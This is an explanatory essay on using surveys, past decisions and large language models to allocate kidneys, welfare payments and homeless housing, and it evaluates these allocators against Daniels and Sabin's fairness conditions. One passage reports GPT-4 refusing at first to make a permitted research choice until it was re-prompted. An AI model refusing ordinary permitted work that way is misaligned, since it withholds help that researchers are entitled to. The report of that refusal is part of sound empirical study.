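People's answers vary from day to day, which limits what a single survey can show. If people give their usual answer 86% of the time, a model that always predicts the usual answer will match only about 86% of the answers they give on any one day. A model that does much better on that day's answers has probably fitted some passing moods as well as values.

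Researchers most need people's answers to close decisions, because these reveal how people weigh one consideration against another, but people are least consistent about them. Someone who prefers a patient gaining 25 years to a similar patient gaining five has revealed almost nothing about how many years they think should outweigh having a dependant.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. With one common type of model, two sessions from the same person produced models that agreed on about 80% of pairs. Part of the disagreement came from having only 60 answers per session, because even when the researchers generated the answers from a rule that never changed, the models agreed on only 88% of pairs. The remaining gap of about eight percentage points suggests that people changed how they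 decided.

Models of different people agreed on 73–75% of pairs, so people seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. This comparison probably makes people look less consistent than they are. To compare different people, the researchers fitted each model to all of a person's sessions, which gave it far more data than a model of one session. With equal data, the models of different people might have agreed less.

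Some participants may not have changed their values. A person who thinks two patients have equally good cases can choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday without contradiction. A tie would represent that person's view accurately, and an allocator could settle it by lottery. Most models instead give one patient a slightly higher score and choose that patient every time.

The samples were small and mostly American, and nobody's life depended on the answers. Doctors or patients might be more consistent. Even so, an institution can rely on one survey for cases where nearly everyone agrees, but for close cases it should ask the same people again on another day.

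### Reasons that a score leaves out

The survey answers record what people chose, but not why. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public in 2024 as they made similar choices. Each person judged three pairs of patients and explained the decisions aloud.

Many surveys of this kind assume that people give each fact a fixed weight and add up the points. Some participants did something like this, but half used thresholds or otherwise changed how a fact counted. Several considered only whether a patient had dependants, because they thought losing a parent was terrible whether there was one child or two. Others counted waiting time only after about five years, having heard that patients live five to ten years on dialysis on average. Two thought dependants mattered only if the children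 or the patient was young.

One participant looked first at years of life gained and considered dependants only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and take three invented patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 0 |
| Y | 16 | 1 |
| Z | 12 | 2 |

This person would choose Y over X and Z over Y, because in each pair the years gained are close and the winner has more dependants. But X would gain eight more years than Z, so the person would choose X over Z. No score can reproduce all three choices, because Y would have to score higher than X, Z higher than Y, and X higher than Z.

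The fault here may be in the rule, not the score. If X, Y and Z all need the same kidney, someone who follows this rule can't choose among them, because each patient loses to one of the others. A model that ranks the three departs from the person's reasoning, but the person might accept this after seeing the problem. But a threshold for dependants causes no such contradiction, and a model that ignores it is wrong about what the person thinks.

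Two people can also give a fact the same weight for different reasons. Some participants counted waiting time because it suggested that a patient was in urgent need, some because it measured how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and some because they thought it fair to serve people in order. If a new treatment made dialysis painless, the people concerned about suffering would have to reconsider how much waiting time should count, while those concerned about fairness would not. A model fitted to one survey would keep giving waiting time the same weight for all of these people.

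A model can be easy to read and still not reflect how a person decides. A designer can publish every weight in a points formula, but those weights won't explain the decisions of someone who decides by thresholds. When Keswani and colleagues described several ways of deciding, most participants thought that weighing up the facts matched their own method well, but they could not say exactly what their weights were.

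Six of the 20 participants were unsure of some judgments, and four changed their minds as they talked about which facts mattered. One first said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't count, then used it as a sign of the patient's quality of life. A survey that asked only for choices would record both views as that person's values, although the second came from thinking harder.

People's explanations of their choices may not be completely accurate, since they can invent good reasons for a choice they made by instinct, but the explanations still give researchers something to test. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) reports high accuracy on kidney comparisons for models built around people's own decision processes. Some of the data came from simulated decision-makers. Because researchers know the rule behind the simulated answers, they can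 check whether a model has recovered it, which they can't do with a real person.

### Inferring values from past decisions

An institution could skip the survey and train a system on its own past decisions. Inferring someone's values from their decisions is called an inverse problem, because it works backwards from the choice to the reasons for it. This is difficult because very different values can lead to the same decisions.

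Suppose an agency has always given cash grants to poorer households before richer ones. By some measure of well-being, a grant is worth 12 units to a poorer household and 8 to a richer one. The agency now has to allocate places in a job-training scheme. A place would give the poorer household 6 units and the richer one 10. The table shows the poorer household's gain multiplied by three possible welfare weights, which set how much its gain counts relative to the richer household's.

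| Poorer household's gain counts | Cash grant: poorer v. richer | Job training: poorer v. richer |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 24 v. 8: poorer first | 12 v. 10: poorer first |
| The same | 12 v. 8: poorer first | 6 v. 10: richer first |
| 20% less | 9.6 v. 8: poorer first | 4.8 v. 10: richer first |

The grant records fit all three sets of values equally well, including one that gives the poor less weight, so the agency can't use the records to decide what to do about job training.

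Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, try to solve this problem by estimating separately how much each household gains. They model the value of helping a household as:

value of helping = welfare weight × (value of the household's gains + value of giving the aid at all)

They applied this to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families an average of about $20 a month if they saw a doctor regularly or sent their children to school. Officials ranked households within poor villages using a formula that estimated poverty from facts such as income, occupation and housing materials. Village meetings then reviewed the list and changed a few decisions.

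The researchers first estimated who gained. Officials had randomly chosen 320 villages to start in summer 1998, while another 186 waited until 2000, so the researchers could compare similar households with and without the money. On average, the programme raised spending per person by about 16%, slightly reduced young children's sick days and hardly changed school attendance. Indigenous households increased their spending more than other households did.

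The researchers then looked for the values that best explained how officials had ranked 7,767 households with children. Working down from the top of the list, they calculated each household's chance of coming next among those left, with a higher chance for households where helping had more value. A computer searched for the welfare weights, and the values for spending, health and schooling, that made the whole order most likely. This method extends the Bradley-Terry model, which compares pairs, to a complete list.

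Indigenous households ranked high. If every household had gained equally, the ranking would imply that a gain to an indigenous household counted 83% more than the same gain to a similar non-indigenous household. But indigenous households gained so much that they would have ranked even higher if everyone's gains had counted equally. Adjusting for these larger gains puts the implied weight on indigenous households about 16% lower than on others, with a margin of error from 4% to 20% lower.

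The ranking implied extra weight for poorer, larger and less educated households. It also implied that less than 1% of the programme's value came from its effects on health and schooling, although policy documents listed both as aims. Officials may still have cared about children's health, because the method measures only how much more they valued it than parents did.

### What the calculation assumes

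To separate officials' values from households' gains, Björkegren and colleagues need facts that affect how much a household gains but not how much officials care about it. They use details of the household's make-up, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, to compare households that officials would value equally but that would gain different amounts. If the households that gain more also rank higher, the ranking reflects gains. Without such facts, an analyst could explain any ranking by saying that officials preferred whoever came first. This comparison fails if, for instance, officials took the number of young women as a sign of need.

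The result for indigenous households also depends on how the researchers measure spending. In their main estimate, a 10% rise in spending counts equally for every household, so the same number of pesos counts as a larger gain for a poorer one. When they counted pesos equally instead, the implied weight on indigenous households became positive, though still smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. Analysts can't easily use past decisions to separate the diminishing benefit of money from the extra moral weight that a prioritarian gives the worse off, because both lead officials to put poor people first. They have to assume how quickly the benefit diminishes, and any priority that remains then looks like moral weight.

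The choice of statistical method mattered less. An earlier version of the study, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), used a more flexible method to estimate gains and a smaller set of households. The implied weight on indigenous households was 11.7% lower than on others.

The most serious problem with copying the officials' values is that officials may have been wrong about who would gain, since they wrote the formula before anyone had measured its effects. If they believed that all households would gain equally, they did intend to strongly favour indigenous households. Björkegren and colleagues therefore claim only to find values consistent with the ranking, and officials can compare those values with what they intended. Officials had designed the formula to predict income poverty, so perhaps nobody had decided how much an indigenous household's gain should count.

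This makes the method better for auditing a policy than for training its replacement. An official who learns that the old ranking implied a lower weight for indigenous households can change that weight, but a system trained to reproduce the ranking would keep it.

### Prejudice and missing facts

An institution's records may accurately reflect practices it never wanted. American organ procurement staff have skipped the waiting list in thousands of decisions that a model could learn from. If the model learned them well, it would break the transplant network's own policy.

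Björkegren and colleagues point out that leaving a sensitive fact out of the analysis can also disguise a prejudice, since a preference based on race may then look like one based on income. They recommend including both the facts that officials ought to use and those that might reveal bias. An institution can then see how much weight each one carries and decide whether to keep that weight. In Mexico, giving every household equal weight would have moved indigenous households much further up the ranking.

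Even a complete list of weights may not reveal prejudice. The St Louis caseworkers may have favoured men for the better housing service because of needs that the records did not show. If so, a model that copied the pattern would favour even men without those needs.

Surveys have a similar problem, because people fill in details that researchers leave out. Two participants in Keswani and colleagues' interviews didn't know how old a patient's children were, so they guessed from the patient's age. Freedman and colleagues' volunteers saw only each patient's age, drinking and general health, so some of them may have preferred the 30-year-old partly because they imagined small children at home. The model would treat that concern as a preference for youth and apply it to a 30-year-old with no children.

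Researchers can test for this by adding the missing fact and seeing whether the other weights change. They can't add every fact, though, and four interviewees said they needed more information before they could judge some cases.

### Whose rule is the average?

Combining many people's answers cancels out some of the day-to-day variation in them, but it can produce a rule that none of those people holds. Suppose half the public cares only about years of life gained and the other half only about waiting time. One patient would gain 20 years and has waited one year, another would gain five and has waited ten, and a third would gain 14 and has waited seven. A rule that combines the two views can choose the third patient, although neither half of the public would.

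Half the public would choose the first patient and half the second. A compromise rule might give one point for every 20 years gained and one for every 10 years waited. The patients would then score 1.1, 1.25 and 1.4, so the kidney would go to the third. This may be reasonable, since the third patient was everyone's second choice, but the institution couldn't truthfully say the system had decided as any of these people would.

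Combining people's reasons can even produce a decision that most of them would reject. For example, three people might be judging the priority of a patient who used to drink heavily. Two believe that drinking caused the illness, and two believe that causing your own illness should lower your priority, but only one believes both. Two of the three would therefore leave the patient's priority unchanged, but a system that took the majority view on each question separately would lower it.

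Averages are also least informative where people are evenly divided. Boerstler and colleagues found that 53% of the answers to one hard pair of patients favoured the patient who would gain fewer years. The study had only 52 participants, and they changed their answers to that pair 14% of the time, so asking them in a different week or asking different people could easily have reversed the result.

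Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a group of people discuss an issue until they agree on a policy. A system could then follow a complete rule that the members had considered and accepted. That rule would represent the assembly better than an average represents a survey's respondents, but someone would still have to show that the assembly represented everyone else.

### Values that change

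A system that reflects people's priorities when it starts may no longer do so a few years later, because those priorities have changed. In 2003, Mexico adopted a new poverty score for PROGRESA, designed to give more priority to older and smaller households. According to Björkegren and colleagues, the implied weight on indigenous households went from about 16% below that on other households to 6% above it. The extra weight on low income also shrank by more than half. A system trained on the 1999 ranking would have kept applying the old weights.

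It is hard to know when such a system should change. If people have learned something or thought more carefully, the system should change too. But if they are reacting to a frightening news story, patients who have waited for years under one rule may reasonably object to a new one. A sudden change in survey answers looks the same in both cases, so the institution needs to ask why people changed their minds.

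The system can also alter the evidence used to retrain it. If a hospital trains a model on its past choices and then follows the model, the next set of records will contain the model's choices. Retraining on those records would confirm the old values even if the staff no longer held them. To detect a change in the staff's values, the hospital would have to keep collecting judgments from people who had not seen the model's answer.

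### Do committees keep society's values any better?

Defenders of learned systems can reply that committees often fail to reproduce society's values too. The Seattle dialysis committee, for example, never settled on an aim and did not have to check its choices against anyone else's. An 80% match with public judgment might sound poor for a computer but still be better than a committee could achieve.

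The reply is reasonable, but the evidence so far can't settle the matter. Researchers have tested models against thousands of survey answers, while hardly anyone has tested a committee against the same answers. A fair comparison would need to do several things:

- Use one standard for both, such as the judgments of a representative group of people who had the relevant information and answered on more than one day.
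- Give the committee and the system the same files, including unusual cases, and send some of them to a second committee.
- Report how often people match their own earlier answers, since neither allocator can be expected to do much better.
- Change one fact at a time, such as whether a former drinker has recovered, to see what each decision depends on.
- Show people the results of a year's decisions without saying who made them, and ask which results they endorse.

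Hiding who made the decisions matters because people may judge the same result differently if they know a computer produced it. Of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 13 thought AI might be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted institutions to be cautious about using it. Some valued human empathy in its own right, which is a reasonable concern but separate from whether the system reproduces their choices.

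The Mexican study includes part of such a comparison. In 2023 Björkegren and colleagues asked 429 residents how they would divide money between different households. At the median, residents gave about 6% less weight to households whose head had finished middle school, while the officials' 1999 ranking implied about 52% less. Yet the researchers estimated that a ranking based on residents' values would have raised average spending by only about 1% and slightly reduced missed school and sickness.

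Officials came close to the average results residents wanted but weighted households quite differently. A family that lost its payment because the mother had finished middle school would have reason to object, even if someone who cares only about totals might call the result a success. The survey and the ranking are also 24 years apart, so some of the difference may come from changes in Mexicans' views.

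A comparison should also record who suffers from each allocator's mistakes. Suppose a model departs from the public's considered judgment in 15 cases out of 100 and a committee in 20. The public might still prefer the committee if all 15 of the model's mistakes disadvantage people with one rare disease, while the committee's are spread across different groups.

A committee's defenders may say that its job is to think, and that it should sometimes depart from what the public would choose. This is a good reason not to judge it by survey answers alone. But the designer of a learned system could defend correcting a prejudice in the data in the same way. Both would then have to persuade people, once they understood the decision, that the departure was an improvement.

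## Do large language models allocate as people do?

All the systems discussed so far have priorities that somebody chose or can look up. A committee votes on the weights in a points rule, and researchers who fit a model to survey answers can look up the weight it gives to age or drinking. A large language model has no list of such weights, and the only way to find its priorities is to ask it to choose between two patients, change their ages and ask again.

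Researchers have to repeat each question many times, because a language model picks each word partly at random and may answer differently the next time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

### Fourteen pairs of patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 14 choices between two patients, which people had faced in an earlier experiment. The models, released in 2024 and 2025, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3, two DeepSeek models and three versions of Gemini. The researchers told the models that the transplant almost always succeeds and that the patient who doesn't get the kidney will probably die within a year. Each patient had an age (18, 32, 55 or 90), a number of alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis (0 to 2) and a number of child dependents (0 to 2). Nine of the pairs differed in only one of these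 facts, and the other five set at least two facts against each other. Each model went through the whole series 60 times.

The models mostly agreed with the human majority when only age or only drinking differed, choosing the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They matched the majority less reliably when only dependents differed. Most people favoured the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the patient with fewer. Claude may simply have tended to pick whoever came first. The patient with fewer dependents came first in all three of these pairs, and when the researchers reversed the order of the patients, Claude's usual choice changed in about five of the study's 14 pairs.

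Two models could also consistently give opposite answers. In one pair, both patients were 32 years old. The first had one dependent and one drink a day, and the second had two dependents and two drinks a day. GPT-4o chose the second patient all 60 times, and Llama 3.3 chose the first all 60 times. A hospital that used only one of these models would have no sign that the case was difficult.

A model that agrees with the majority about dependents could still be wrong. The US lung score gives no points for having children, and a childless patient could reasonably object to a rule that did. The 14 pairs also leave out blood type, waiting time and much else that a doctor would want to know. The experiment can therefore show which facts affect a model's choices, but not whether the model would follow a real allocation policy.

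### When one fact settles everything

The same researchers gave the models Freedman and colleagues' eight types of kidney patient, who are young or old, light or heavy drinkers, and either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Every model put the two types of young light drinker at the top and the two types of old heavy drinker at the bottom, as people had. The rankings differed in the middle, where ordering the patients means weighing youth against drinking.

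People generally cared most about age, but they would still choose an old, healthy light drinker over a young heavy drinker who had had cancer. The DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always favoured the lighter drinker, regardless of age or health. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked all eight types of patient in the same order as people.

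Persad and colleagues rejected rules that always put one fact first, because a tiny difference in that fact would outweigh a huge difference in another. But the survey's two ages were 40 years apart, so the answers don't show whether the DeepSeek models would also choose a 30-year-old heavy drinker over a 31-year-old who hardly drank.

Even these rigid priorities depended on how the researchers asked the questions. They normally kept all the earlier questions and answers in the conversation, as a person taking the survey would remember them. When they asked each question in a new conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first every time. It is hard to say which priority was really GPT-4o's. The danger for a hospital is that the patients a model considered in the morning could affect how it ranks patients in the afternoon.

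Temperature probably mattered less than the published results suggest. For six of the nine models, the preferred patient changed in the same two scenarios whether the researchers lowered or raised the temperature. The figures for those two scenarios appear to be swapped in the tables, and swapping them back removes most of the change.

The researchers also tested the models on some of the pairs of patients from Boerstler and colleagues' study of people who change their answers. On the easy pairs, where more than 90% of people typically agreed, the models made the same choice as most people. On the hard pairs, most models often chose the patient that fewer people had chosen. They gave more weight than people did to expected years of life, hours of work after the transplant and a patient's criminal record, and less to waiting time and obesity. But people were divided on these pairs and often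 changed their minds, so a model that disagrees with a narrow majority still agrees with many people.

### Models that rarely hesitate

Across the 14 pairs, 17.31% of people's answers went against the most common human answer. For the eight models with published figures, between 0.24% (Llama 3.3) and 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of answers went against the model's own most common answer. These percentages measure how much the answers varied, so a model could score close to zero even if its most common answer differed from people's for every pair.

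The comparison sets many different people against one model answering repeatedly, which might seem unfair. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would use a model this way, putting every case to the same system. They are right that the disagreement among people then disappears. If people divide 60 to 40 between two types of patient and the model always picks the type the majority favors, patients of the other type lose every time. But a points rule does the same, and most people want an allocator to treat like cases alike. The variety of human answers is a reason to be less confident in a model's verdict, and perhaps to hold a lottery, but not to want the model to be inconsistent.

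The researchers added a third option, "Flip a coin". People chose it at a fairly steady rate across the scenarios, while most models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than any other model, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin option with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference to most models. At a very high temperature, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 nearly always chose the coin, but much of their output was gibberish, so raising the temperature doesn't fix overconfidence.

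A user who sees only the final choice can't tell a close case from an obvious one. Dickerson and colleagues suggest showing several plausible recommendations with estimates of how often people would support each, and recording when a model declines to choose. The estimates would help only if they were accurate, and the models' own answers give little reason to expect that.

### What a few thousand human choices can repair

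The researchers fine-tuned four open models, which means they trained the finished models further on examples. They changed only a small set of added parameters. The examples came from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients. The researchers trained the models on each person's first 30 answers, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the last ten. For comparison, they also trained a small decision tree.

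| Human choices predicted | Two patients, before | Two patients, after | With a coin option, before | With a coin option, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |

Before the training, these models predicted people's choices little better than guessing would. They picked the lighter drinker less often than people did, and the training largely corrected this. It also moved their choices about dependents closer to people's. Still, the best language model was only about as accurate as the decision tree, which fits on a single page. When the only information about each patient is three facts in a table, the language model seems to be more expensive and harder to understand without matching people's choices any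 better. Any advantage would have to come from reading case notes that don't fit in a table, which this experiment didn't test.

Training taught the models to express indecision, but mostly not in the cases where people did. None of the four models chose to toss a coin before training, and all of them sometimes did afterwards. However, more than 60% of their coin tosses came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they did not toss a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

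This is a demanding test, because each person judged a different set of pairs and the model wasn't told whose answer it was predicting. Two sensible people may disagree about whether a case is close enough to decide by coin toss, and no model could match both. A better test would be to ask many people about the same pair and check whether the model tosses the coin more often where more of them do.

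Giving a model examples in the prompt, without training it, worked much less well. The researchers showed eight models 20 of one person's decisions and asked them to predict that person's other 20. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 57%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 58% to 64%. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82%, so the examples contained a lot of information about each person's values, but the language models used little of it. A doctor who pasted a committee's past decisions into one of these chatbots should not have trusted its prediction of the next one.

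### Ranking homeless households

Survey respondents choose alone and in seconds, without a committee's chance to question a doctor and argue for an hour, so a model's choices might differ from theirs and still match those of professionals. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, compared language models with both laypeople and professionals, using homelessness services in St Louis, where some of the same researchers had earlier studied caseworkers' discretion.

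The researchers began with ten pairs of households that 458 online volunteers had judged in an earlier study. One household in each pair would get a place in transitional housing and the other a bed in an emergency shelter. Eight models made each choice ten times. GPT-4 at first replied that it was not qualified to decide, so the researchers repeated the prompt until it chose.

When the models were given only facts such as income, disability and the number of children, they favoured the household at higher risk of returning to homelessness in some pairs and the household at lower risk in others. The volunteers had been similarly inconsistent. When the models were given only the predicted risks, each strongly favoured one type of household. GPT-3.5 chose the higher-risk household 94% of the time, and the other seven models favoured the lower-risk one. An agency that replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4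 could therefore have unintentionally reversed its priorities, even though federal policy tells agencies to put the most vulnerable first.

The more realistic test used confidential questionnaires that 1,584 households had completed between 2021 and 2024. Because the researchers would not send this information to outside companies, they used two small models that could run on their own computers, DeepSeek-7B (released November 2023) and Llama-3-8B (April 2024). Each model compared about 40% of all possible pairs of households, and a standard method turned the results into a full ranking. They then repeated the whole process.

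The table shows how closely each model's two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means the order was identical, and 0 means a household's place in one ranking doesn't help predict its place in the other.

| Group | Households | Llama, first run v. second | DeepSeek, first run v. second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

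Each single adult took part in about 130 comparisons per run, so a model that ranked vulnerability consistently should have produced two similar lists. Instead, a young person's place in DeepSeek's ranking was almost entirely due to chance. A fair lottery also relies on chance, but it does so openly and with odds that someone has set.

The models in the kidney studies were too consistent, whereas the models in this one were hardly consistent at all. This may be because three facts described each kidney patient, while the questionnaires contained dozens of answers. The facts that seemed to influence a ranking most changed between runs, and some of them were questions that people had not answered. The models were also much smaller than most of those in the kidney study, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones. It is more relevant to agencies whose privacy rules limit them to models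 they can run themselves.

Pokharel and colleagues then compared the rankings with two official scores that St Louis has used. One, the VI-SPDAT, adds up points from a questionnaire about things like health and housing history, and more than a thousand North American communities have adopted it. The other measures medical frailty. The models' rankings barely correlated with either score (−0.20 to 0.22). Llama's rankings had a slight negative correlation with the VI-SPDAT in all three groups and DeepSeek's had a slight positive one, which suggests that the two models did not agree with each other either.

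Critics say that the VI-SPDAT is biased against some groups and oversimplifies people's needs, so disagreeing with it is not necessarily a fault. If the models' rankings had reflected needs that the score misses, they might have come closer than the VI-SPDAT to the decisions of people who knew the households, but they did not. Among single adults, the VI-SPDAT ranked someone who later received intensive housing help above someone who did not about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama and about 52% for DeepSeek, which is barely better than chance. For families and young people, every ranking, official or not, scored between 51% and 57%.

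Who gets housed depends in large part on which homes are free that week, so no ranking could have predicted these decisions well. The earlier decision trees predicted the same city's caseworkers far better, but the researchers had trained them on the caseworkers' records. The language models had no information about local decisions or how the city sets its priorities, so there is no obvious reason to expect their rankings to reflect those priorities.

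### Blame without consequences

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested twelve models, including the newest in this research. Eight came out between February and April 2026, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4. They ran seven of the twelve both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, for a total of 19 versions.

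The cases came from experiments with people. Two patients need the same kidney and are alike except that Patient B smoked, drank heavily, abused drugs or ate badly, which can contribute to kidney failure. The researchers asked how responsible B was for the habit, the illness and not being chosen. In a separate set of cases, B had given up the habit, and a doctor expected B to do as well as Patient A after the transplant. The models then had to give the kidney to A, give it to B or decide randomly.

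| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| B is responsible for the habit (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| B is responsible for the illness (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| B is responsible for not being chosen (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Deciding by B's habit would be unfair (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Gives the kidney to A | 67.6% | 9.4% of answers from reasoning models, 24.7% from others |

The models blamed B about as much as people did and, like people, blamed B less for missing out on the kidney if B had given up the habit. But about two-thirds of people gave the kidney to A, while the models chose randomly in 82.6% of their answers. Two exceptions were Llama 4 Scout, which gave the kidney to A nearly every time, and GPT-5.4-mini, which gave it to B in about a fifth of its answers, compared with 3.2% of people's.

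Models also assigned B much less blame if B could not easily have learned that the habit was dangerous, while people's ratings barely changed. Among models without thinking, the share of answers that gave A the kidney fell from 37.4% when B knew the risk to 12.6% when B had no easy way to find out. The models assigned just as little blame if somebody had told B that the habit was safe, whether that was a person or an AI system. This leniency would help people from communities with poor health information, but an allocator who relied on it would have to find out what each patient had known years earlier.

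Oddly, these models nearly always drew lots, whereas the earlier ones hardly ever did. Hosseini and colleagues changed "Decide Randomly" to "flip a coin" to check whether the wording was responsible, but the models still chose that option. They think the cases explain the difference, because the two patients had equal prospects and only B's past conduct separated them. In the earlier study, nobody had told the models that a heavy drinker would do as well as a light one. Another possible explanation is that newer models behave differently, and only Llama 3.3 was in both studies. Testing the 2026 models on the 14 older pairs would help settle the question.

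### Is it wrong to ignore blame?

The models' answers do not contradict each other, because a person can be responsible for getting into danger without having a weaker claim to be rescued. For example, a climber who ignores a storm warning is responsible for being stranded, but a rescue team need not save the careful climbers first.

The cases were also unusually favourable to a lottery. Since A and B would gain equally from the kidney, neither a utilitarian nor a prioritarian has a reason to prefer A, and Broome would draw lots unless B's conduct had weakened B's claim. Defenders of the majority can reply that it had, because A did nothing to create the shortage and a choice B made is a better way to break the tie than a coin toss. This view is respectable, but it is less convincing when B was addicted, and B has already changed. About 29% of people also decided randomly, so the models'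 choice matched that of a substantial minority.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the model is for. A hospital that has promised to follow public opinion shouldn't use a model that departs from it, even for a good reason. But the same model would fit the policy of a hospital that ignores past conduct better than public opinion would. The survey answers also don't show what people would think after hearing the arguments for a lottery. The human data came mainly from educated Western populations, and views about blame vary between cultures.

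Hosseini and colleagues describe the models' position as a stable commitment to fair procedure, pointing out that thinking made most models assign more responsibility without making them more willing to act on it. Where models blamed B but still drew lots, most of their written reasoning acknowledged B's responsibility and then set it aside in the name of fairness or equal treatment. This suggests such a commitment, but the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. The researchers accept that training may have encouraged the lottery, because people who rate answers tend to mark down anything that looks discriminatory, but they doubt that this fully explains it. Longer reasoning could as easily elaborate a habit learned in training as correct it.

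Someone who ignores blame but cares about results should still count smoking when it makes treatment less likely to work, so a case of this kind is a better test of that commitment. The researchers tried one in which two patients needed a hip replacement and smoking raised the risk of infection and slow healing. On average, 23% of answers favoured the non-smoker, compared with 16% for the kidney and 12% for a lung cancer drug. Most of the rise came from a few models. Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking never chose the non-smoker for the kidney but did so 85% of the time for the hip. Most of the other models still drew lots, perhaps because Patient B had already stopped smoking.

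In none of the cases did drawing lots mean giving up much benefit. If A would live 15 years with the kidney and B only ten, drawing lots would lose two and a half years on average compared with giving the kidney to A. Choosing a lottery in that case would be much more controversial than using one to break a tie. Researchers could widen the gap a year at a time to find the point at which each model stops choosing the lottery, and do the same with people.

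## What is owed to people who are refused?

An allocator who gives the organ to patient B refuses it to A, C and D. C, who will die in about ten weeks, can hardly insist on getting it, since somebody had to go without. But C may want to know why B came first, and what to do if the hospital had its facts wrong. An institution can fail to answer these questions whether it decides by committee or by algorithm.

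### Why Daniels and Sabin turned to procedure

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed "accountability for reasonableness" for insurers and public agencies that decide which treatments to pay for. In *Accountability for reasonableness*, Daniels (2000) recalls that some countries first set up national commissions to write principles, which proved too general and unclear to settle real disputes. Reasonable people disagreed about how much priority to give the worst off, and about when benefits to different people could be added together. Daniels thought they might still agree on a fair way to decide.

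His approach depends on the difference between a right decision and a legitimate one. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* gives the example of a fair trial, where we can accept a verdict of not guilty as legitimate even if we disagree with it. Similarly, C might believe that the sickest should come first and still accept the decision to give B the transplant, if the people who made it had the authority to do so and used it properly.

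Daniels and Sabin (2008) restated their four conditions in an update, also called *Accountability for reasonableness*, and *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* spells them out more fully:

- Publicity: the institution makes its decisions public, along with the reasons for them.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would agree are relevant. Fair-minded people are those who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other.
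- Appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the institution can revise it in light of new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the institution meets the other three conditions.

To satisfy the relevance condition, C only has to accept that years of life gained are a fair thing to consider, even if C disagrees that B should win. Urgency, age and waiting time would probably meet the condition too, so it can't settle which of the four patients should win. In *Just health*, Daniels responds to the bioethicist Annette Rid's complaint that the condition is unclear and accomplishes little. He accepts that people may have to vote when they can't agree, but he wants them to deliberate first, so that even those who lose the vote can see the winning reasons as relevant. The condition does exclude some reasons. For example, a Seattle patient who never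 went to church could fairly reject the surgeon's interest in church work.

### How four allocators measure up

Daniels and Sabin had policy decisions in mind, such as whether to fund a drug. Their conditions need some adapting when an institution must choose between two people, and they fit some allocators better than others.

| | Case committee | Published point score | Opaque predictive model | Language model |
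|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Often fails | Passes | Passes in part | Passes in part |
| Relevance | Depends on its real reasons | Passes if someone defends the weights | Clear for the target, unclear for the inputs | Unclear |
| Appeal | Passes if a new panel hears it | Passes for facts, slow for weights | Passes for facts only | Fails on current evidence |
| Enforcement | Needs a record of each case | Easiest | Needs outside tests | Needs repeated tests of one fixed version |

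The Seattle committee met anonymously and never settled its criteria, so it failed on publicity and nobody outside could examine its reasons. More conventional bodies also fall short. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* evaluated an Ontario programme for managing waiting times, in which most expert panels relied on similar reasons but did not try to state them explicitly or apply them consistently. The programme also left the public out of its decisions, so nobody could tell whether ordinary people would have found those reasons relevant. A committee is better placed to hear appeals because it can consider facts that nobody foresaw, as the UK's liver appeals panel does for patients who fall outside the usual criteria.

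A committee can have public support without meeting the enforcement condition. In Israel, no statute requires the national committee that advises on funding medical technologies to publish its decisions or reasons, according to *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees*. A health ministry protocol sets out how the committee works, and appeals to the Supreme Court refer to that protocol. The public has steadily supported the committee, partly because people see it as transparent, but a future committee could become more secretive without breaking a statute.

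A published point score does well on publicity, because a lung patient in the United States can look up the weights and check the sum. Without a record of the reasons, though, patients would know the weights but not why anyone chose them. The lung committee could defend its weight for ease of placement by pointing to its simulations. Patients can get a wrong blood type corrected quickly, but changing a weight may take years. Enforcement is easy in principle, since anyone with the data can recalculate a ranking, but American procurement staff still skipped the list.

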